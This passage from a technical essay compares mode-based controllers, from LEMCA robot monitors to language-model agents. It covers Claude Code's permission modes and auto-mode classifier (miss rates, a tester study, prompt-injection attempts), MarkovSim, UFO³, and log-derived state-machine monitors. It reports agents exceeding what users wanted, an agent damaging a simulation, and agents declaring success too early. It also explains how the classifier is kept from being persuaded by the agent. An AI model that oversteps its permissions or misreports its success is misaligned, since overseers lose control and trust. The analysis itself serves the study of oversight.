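In the other tasks, the written rule is only an example for the monitor to imitate, and the monitor may not be able to do so. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, describe the general problem of a student network that has less information than its teacher. In LEMCA, this problem would arise if two situations *s*₁ and *s*₂ produced the same sensor data but the written rule prescribed different next modes for them. The monitor would have to treat both alike, so it would be wrong in at least one, however long it trained.

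*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) describes a student agent on a line with a goal at one end. Its teacher knows which end, but the student cannot see that far. If the student imitates the teacher, it moves left or right with equal probability until it sees an end. A LEMCA monitor always chooses the mode it rates as most likely, so in an ambiguous situation it tends to make whichever decision was more common in training.

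The cup task shows how limiting sensor use can cause this problem. After the catch, the robot turns off all its sensors, so the monitor in that mode receives no information about the ball. If an engineer added the rule "if the ball falls out, start again", the monitor couldn't follow it, even though the wording is clear. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that making the monitor and controller share sensors is a simplification, and say that separating them would be straightforward.

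The third training stage can also hide differences between the rule and the monitor. The controllers learn to work with the monitor's decisions, including the wrong ones, so good performance doesn't prove that the robot switches when the rule requires it. Krishna and colleagues do not report how often the two agree. An engineer could measure this by running both in the simulator and counting the steps where they differ. Mammadov and colleagues avoid such differences by training the teacher only on information that the student can also recover. For LEMCA, this would mean accepting only rules that the current mode's sensors can support.

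Other designs make different parts readable. *Program Machine Policy* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses readable programs as modes and a neural network to switch between them, then extracts a state machine from the trained network to explain the switching. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier controller by Inala and colleagues for leaving a parking space. In the paper's example, the car moves forward and to the left until it is within 0.30 of the car in front, then backs up to the right, and repeats this until it has room to leave.

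| Controller | What acts within a mode | What changes the mode |
|---|---|---|
| LEMCA, learned tasks | Neural network | Neural network that imitates a readable rule |
| LEMCA, driving task | Planning algorithm with readable settings | Readable rule |
| Lin and colleagues | Readable program | Neural network |
| Inala and colleagues, parking | Fixed, readable action | Readable rule |

Readable rules are easier to inspect but not necessarily more reliable. Rajabpour and colleagues re-examined a racing simulation in which readable programs had coped with new tracks while neural networks crashed. When they changed the reward to discourage speeding, most of the networks that had learned the training track also completed the new ones.

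### Efficiency and safety

Krishna and colleagues tested LEMCA only in simulation. Controllers designed in simulation often perform worse on real robots, a problem that *Towards an integrated automatic design process for robot swarms* calls the reality gap. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* compared several methods for designing controllers for groups of robots. The few differences between the methods in simulation disappeared on real robots. The real robots also clustered against walls more often, probably because the simulation modelled friction badly. A LEMCA design could have a similar problem if it used less sensing by relying on a detail of the simulator.

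The search also minimises cost, and safety counts only as far as the performance requirement includes it. The driving task's strictest requirement allows collisions in up to 2% of the steps in nine out of ten runs, which is 10 steps in a full run of 500. The remaining runs may have more collisions, and up to a fifth of all runs may fail to reach the goal. The simulated robot passes through whatever it hits and continues.

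Unlike the simple, proven fallback in a Simplex design, panic mode relies on demanding computation, and nobody has proved that it avoids collisions. It may also start too late, because the search may choose a gap of up to 20 steps, or one second, between plans, and at top speed the robot covers five metres in that time. A Simplex engineer would calculate how much extra distance the gap requires, whereas LEMCA's search only tests whether a threshold works well enough over 1,000 simulated runs.

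The cost formula also has no term for switching, so a design that switches rapidly back and forth between cruise and alert scores no worse unless its driving gets worse. On a real robot, repeatedly starting and stopping a sensor could take time and energy, which would reduce the saving.

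## Language-model agents with permission modes and state-machine workflows

In a language-model agent, the model is the controller, whereas LEMCA uses its language model only to design a robot's modes before the robot starts driving. The agent's model reads a request, chooses an action such as running a command or editing a file, receives the result, and chooses again. Each action is a tool call, and an ordinary program called the harness carries it out. Designers can't list everything the model might choose, so they build modes into the harness. Some modes limit which tool calls the model may make, and others fix the order of its work.

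### Claude Code's permission modes

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits a user's files and runs commands on their computer. Its permission mode determines which actions it may take without asking. The table summarises the modes described in *Choose a permission mode*, part of the product's documentation.

| Mode | What runs without asking | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
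| Manual | Reading files | Claude Code asks the user |
| Accept edits | Reading, plus edits and simple file commands in the working directory | Claude Code asks the user |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands that a classifier approves | Edits normally wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Reading, edits in the working directory, and whatever else a classifier approves | Claude Code blocks them and tells the agent why |
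| Don't ask | Reading, plus actions the user approved in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Claude Code asks or refuses |

The classifier in auto mode is a second language model that reviews actions in place of the user. It checks most shell commands and network requests before they run. According to Anthropic, by default it blocks actions such as deploying software to production, deleting cloud storage in bulk and sending sensitive data to outside services. When an action is blocked, the agent can look for a safer way to do the job.

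The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision and keeps hostile text on web pages from reaching it. But the classifier also loses useful information. For example, if the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

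Users and organisations can also write their own rules. A deny rule blocks matching actions in every mode, including bypass permissions, with a few narrow exceptions. An ask rule requires a person's approval in every mode except "don't ask", where Claude Code refuses the action. By default, no mode automatically approves a command that Claude Code recognises as deleting the user's home directory.

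For agents that developers build on the same software, Anthropic says the developer's own checks apply first, followed by deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode and finally allow rules, which approve actions in advance. The mode therefore applies only to actions that the earlier checks and rules have not settled.

### Changing the mode

People make most mode changes. In a terminal, the user presses Shift+Tab to cycle through the available modes, and a status bar shows the active one, such as "manual mode on". As of September 2026, asking Claude in the chat to change the mode had no effect. Administrators can set the starting mode for an organisation and remove auto mode or bypass-permissions mode. In current versions, interactive sessions start in auto mode unless someone has chosen another, while automated runs start in manual mode.

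The software makes some mode changes itself. A session leaves auto mode if an administrator disables that mode. In agents built on the same software, a session also falls back to Manual mode if it switches to a language model that auto mode doesn't support. Switching back to the earlier model doesn't restore auto mode, so someone has to select it again.

Auto mode also pauses if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total. Users can't change these thresholds. Claude Code then asks the user about the action, and auto mode resumes when the user approves it. In an automated run with nobody to ask, the action stays blocked and the agent keeps working, whereas earlier versions ended the run. Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, so the blocks that cause a pause are often false alarms.

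The mode can change while the classifier is still checking an action. If Claude Code wouldn't have consulted the classifier in the new mode, it discards the verdict and either asks the user or refuses the action. Without this rule, an approval given in auto mode could take effect after the user had switched to Manual to stop that kind of action.

Shift+Tab can cause mode confusion in plan mode because its effect changes once the agent has presented a finished plan. The key normally moves the session to another mode, but at that point it approves the plan and the agent starts editing. A user who only wanted to leave plan mode would have authorised the work.

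Plan mode also works differently depending on how the session began. Normally the harness blocks edits until the user approves a plan. In a terminal session where bypass permissions is available, the agent is instructed not to edit, but the harness doesn't block an edit if the agent attempts one. The user can't tell from the name "plan mode" whether the harness enforces the limit.

### The evidence for automatic approval

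Anthropic first released auto mode as an optional preview and advised people to use it in isolated environments, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that many users had been approving requests out of habit. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. The 97% alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful user would approve the same share if 97% of the requests were harmless. Testing whether users pay attention would require showing them commands known to be dangerous.

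Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured, and they worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran, and a classifier judged the same commands.

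| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943, because the testers blocked just six of the 116 that the classifier let through. Testers might do better if they saw fewer prompts, since they blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

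The testers had no code of their own at risk, so developers protecting a real project may read more carefully. The study also used obvious dangers and measured only whether they were blocked, so it gives no false-alarm rate. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. Even so, these weaknesses can't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The study is good evidence that the classifier beats routine clicking, but it provides little evidence about how well an expert would do when checking one risky change with care.

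Anthropic has published several miss rates for the classifier, meaning the share of dangerous actions that it allows.

| Test | Number of dangerous actions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions in which the agent exceeded what the user wanted | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands in the study with testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Not given | 7% |

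The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to everyday use because it comes from actions in real sessions. But with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, measured a 12% miss rate before Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings. Anthropic warns that the later 7% rate does not apply to ordinary use, since the attacks were built to find weaknesses.

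Lowering the classifier's miss rate would mean more interruptions. The classifier first runs a fast filter that leans towards blocking, then a slower review of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the 52 real actions but blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Adding the review cut false alarms to 0.4%, or about 40 calls instead of 850, but raised misses to 17%.

Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A language model graded each session for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Serious harm of this kind appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. But users choose their mode according to the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode whenever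 he changes live infrastructure, so he can check each tool call by hand. If many users do the same, the manual sessions contain riskier work, which would explain part of the difference.

Another test concerned prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, even without auto mode, such attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, so the result is weak evidence of what the classifier adds.

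These results raise a concern about returning to manual approval after repeated blocks. A Simplex design falls back to a controller that engineers have verified, but this design falls back to a person, and people did much worse than the classifier in Anthropic's study. A prompt that appears after three blocks is rarer than a routine one and may get more attention, but Anthropic didn't test this.

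### MarkovSim

Auto mode checks one action at a time and leaves the order of the work to the agent. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) uses a finite state machine to set much of that order. Its agents run finite element analysis, which divides an object into small pieces to calculate properties such as the stress in a membrane or the vibration frequency of a beam. A single simulation can require more than 1,000 calls to the language model, and such models become less reliable as the record of their earlier work grows.

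One agent turns the engineer's request into a full specification, and another plans the simulation as a series of steps. Both work in a state called Analysis, move to Ask Human when they need information or a review, and reach Accept only when the engineer approves the result. A third agent then carries out the plan.

| Current state | What happens | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Agent writes a script for the current step | Verification |
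| Verification | Script passes its checks on a temporary copy of the simulation model | Generation for the next step, or the end |
| Verification | A check fails | Refinement |
| Verification | Agent needs the engineer | Ask Human |
| Refinement | Agent revises the script | Verification |
| Ask Human | Engineer replies | Verification |
| Any | Agent itself fails | Exception, then back to the interrupted state |

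The agent leaves a state by naming the next one, and the harness makes the change only if that transition is on its list of allowed transitions. No transition leads from Generation straight to the next step, so the agent can't skip Verification. The state also limits what the agent can do, since it can consult the simulation software's manual only during Verification.

During Verification, the simulation software first reports whether the script runs. The agent then checks whether the result matches the intended physics, either by reading values from the simulation model or by examining an image of it. In one run, a step that named the edges and points of a hemispherical shell took four attempts, so the agent went through Refinement three times.

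Each time the agent enters Generation, Verification or Refinement, the harness also replaces the language model's working record with a short summary that contains the current state, the plan for the step and a list of what the simulation model contains so far. Everything else stays in files that the agent can open. Beggs and Tucker's transitions similarly drop data that the next mode doesn't need, but they don't keep a copy. The agent started each state with about 11,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and never went above 55,000, whether a run took 507 calls or 1,144.

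Lei and colleagues ran the system three times on each of six benchmark problems, and 16 of the 18 runs came within 10% of the reference answer. The agents entered Refinement 134 times, including 117 times to correct an error before it reached the finished part of the simulation. Eight errors got past the checks in the step where they occurred, and the agents later repaired seven of them.

In both failed runs, the state machine worked as designed, but its fixed order of steps did not prevent the errors. In one run, two steps used different units. Each step was sound by itself, and the conflict appeared only when the agent extracted the results. The agent then damaged the simulation model while trying to fix the problem. In the other run, the agent reported a stress of the right size with the wrong sign, and neither the checks nor the engineer's review caught it.

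In these tests, the engineer was a more capable language model than the one running the agents. It reviewed the work about seven times per run and asked for a correction in 27 of 134 reviews. Human engineers might catch more errors, or fewer if they got bored. Lei and colleagues didn't test a version without the state machine, so the 16 successes don't show how much the fixed order contributed.

### UFO³

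MarkovSim's agent chooses its next state from a short list that forces it through a check. *UFO³* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model more freedom. The system divides a request, such as collecting logs from three servers and writing a report on a laptop, among agents on several computers and phones. The model's reasoning can determine each device agent's next state, but fixed rules can take over after an error, a timeout or an outside event.

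The agent for Linux computers has only three states: Continue, Finish and Fail. The model chooses commands, runs them and records the results all in Continue, so an observer who sees that state learns only that the task isn't over. The state machine has no verification state between Continue and Finish, so it doesn't stop the model from declaring success too early.

UFO³ puts its firmer limits on the plan that connects the devices. A central agent writes the plan as a graph of tasks, with arrows showing which must finish before others can start, and may rewrite it as results arrive. An ordinary program checks every rewrite. It allows at most one device per task, rejects circular dependencies, and blocks changes to tasks that are running or have ended. While the central agent is editing, the program stops assigning new tasks so no device starts work from an outdated plan.

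In a test with 55 tasks on five computers, UFO³ completed 70.9% of the tasks and 83.3% of the subtasks. It took 31% less time than a version that did one thing at a time. Five of the tasks were deliberately impossible, to test whether the system would recognise this and stop safely.

We can't tell from these figures and MarkovSim's 16 out of 18 which design is better, because the tasks and language models were different and a reviewer corrected MarkovSim along the way. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare UFO³ with other agent systems because they knew of none that could coordinate Windows and Linux computers in this way.

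### State machines recovered from logs

Many agents have no designed states at all. The model calls whatever tool it thinks fit until it stops, and the only record is a long log. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build a state machine from such logs afterwards:

1. A program reduces each entry in the log to a short label for the activity, such as "search" or "edit".
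2. It arranges the sequences of labels from all the runs in a tree that branches wherever two runs differ.
3. It merges all points in the tree that follow the same activity. Every "search" becomes one state, however early or late it came in a run.
4. It drops a transition that occurred only once, unless nothing else ever followed that state.

The merged machine has one state for each activity, plus a start state. If runs often go from search to edit and back to search, the machine contains a loop between the two, so it can follow new runs that repeat the pattern more times than any run in the logs. The machines built from twelve public datasets had 7 to 43 states, and each took less than a second to build on a single processor core. In the datasets tested, they rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of real sequences whose steps had been shuffled, so they capture the order in which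 tools are used as well as which tools are used.

Knowing an agent's current activity reduces the uncertainty about its next one, measured in bits, by 51% to 68%. For an agent with 16 equally likely activities, the uncertainty would fall from 4 bits to between 1.3 and 2 bits. Guessing the next activity would then be about as hard as guessing among two to four equally likely options.

The machine can also help to predict failure. One method estimates how often each activity follows another in successful runs (*P*₊) and in failed runs (*P*₋). For a run of *T* steps, the score is

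(1/*T*) ∑ log₂(*P*₊/*P*₋)

A positive score means the run looks more like the successes. Take an invented coding agent that has just edited a file:

| Next activity | Share in successful runs | Share in failed runs | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 80% | 40% | +1 |
| Edit again | 20% | 60% | −1.58 |

If the agent tests after one edit but edits again after two others, the run scores (1 − 1.58 − 1.58)/3 ≈ −0.72, so it resembles the failed runs.

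Cho and colleagues measure their predictions by the chance that a failed run gets a worse score than a successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best of their results on new runs from nine datasets was 0.94, and a typical result is lower. On SWE-agent, a coding agent, a monitor could rank failing runs above passing ones while they were still in progress.

Stopping runs early wastes some work even with a good predictor. Suppose 20 of 100 runs will fail, and a monitor stops 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It stops 16 runs that would have failed and 8 that would have succeeded, so a third of the stops are mistakes. Alerting a person to review flagged runs instead would waste less work.

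The labels also leave out most of what the agent does. Searching the right file and searching the wrong one may both count as "search". MarkovSim's run with the wrong sign probably went through mostly the same activities as a correct run, so a state machine built from labels alone would have had little chance of detecting the error.

Cho and colleagues built one state machine from the logs of four language models doing the same customer-service tasks, and it could completely replay each model's runs. They conclude that the harness and the tasks shape the pattern of behaviour more than the choice of model does. Because the machine was built from all four models' logs, the result better supports the narrower claim that the models moved between activities in ways that one small machine can represent, though not necessarily equally often or equally well.

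### What a mode guarantees for an agent

A harness can enforce rules about any event it controls. When plan mode works as a barrier, "no edits before approval" is a safety property like those of the cruise control. Engineers could check the harness against it without knowing anything about the language model. MarkovSim's harness similarly guarantees that no step joins the simulation without passing through Verification. Neither guarantee covers the quality of the model's work within these limits, so the model may still write a bad plan that the user approves, or run a check that doesn't test the right thing.

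Auto mode provides weaker protection because a language model applies most of its rules. If a user types "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block any upload of the agent's changes. But the instruction exists only in the conversation, and Claude Code may drop it when it condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a firm guarantee. Most edits inside the working directory skip the classifier because users can review them later through version control.

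A state machine recovered from logs records which activities followed which, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent won't do something new on the next run. Cho and colleagues add that logs aren't enough to identify the process that produced them, because they contain only what the agent did and no examples of what it would never do.

Engineers could enforce the recovered state machine by having the harness refuse any transition missing from it. This would rarely interrupt ordinary runs, since the recovered machines replay new runs almost completely. The harness would refuse unusual steps, including some that are the right response to an unusual problem. It would not stop an agent from deleting the wrong file through a familiar sequence of search, edit and execute.
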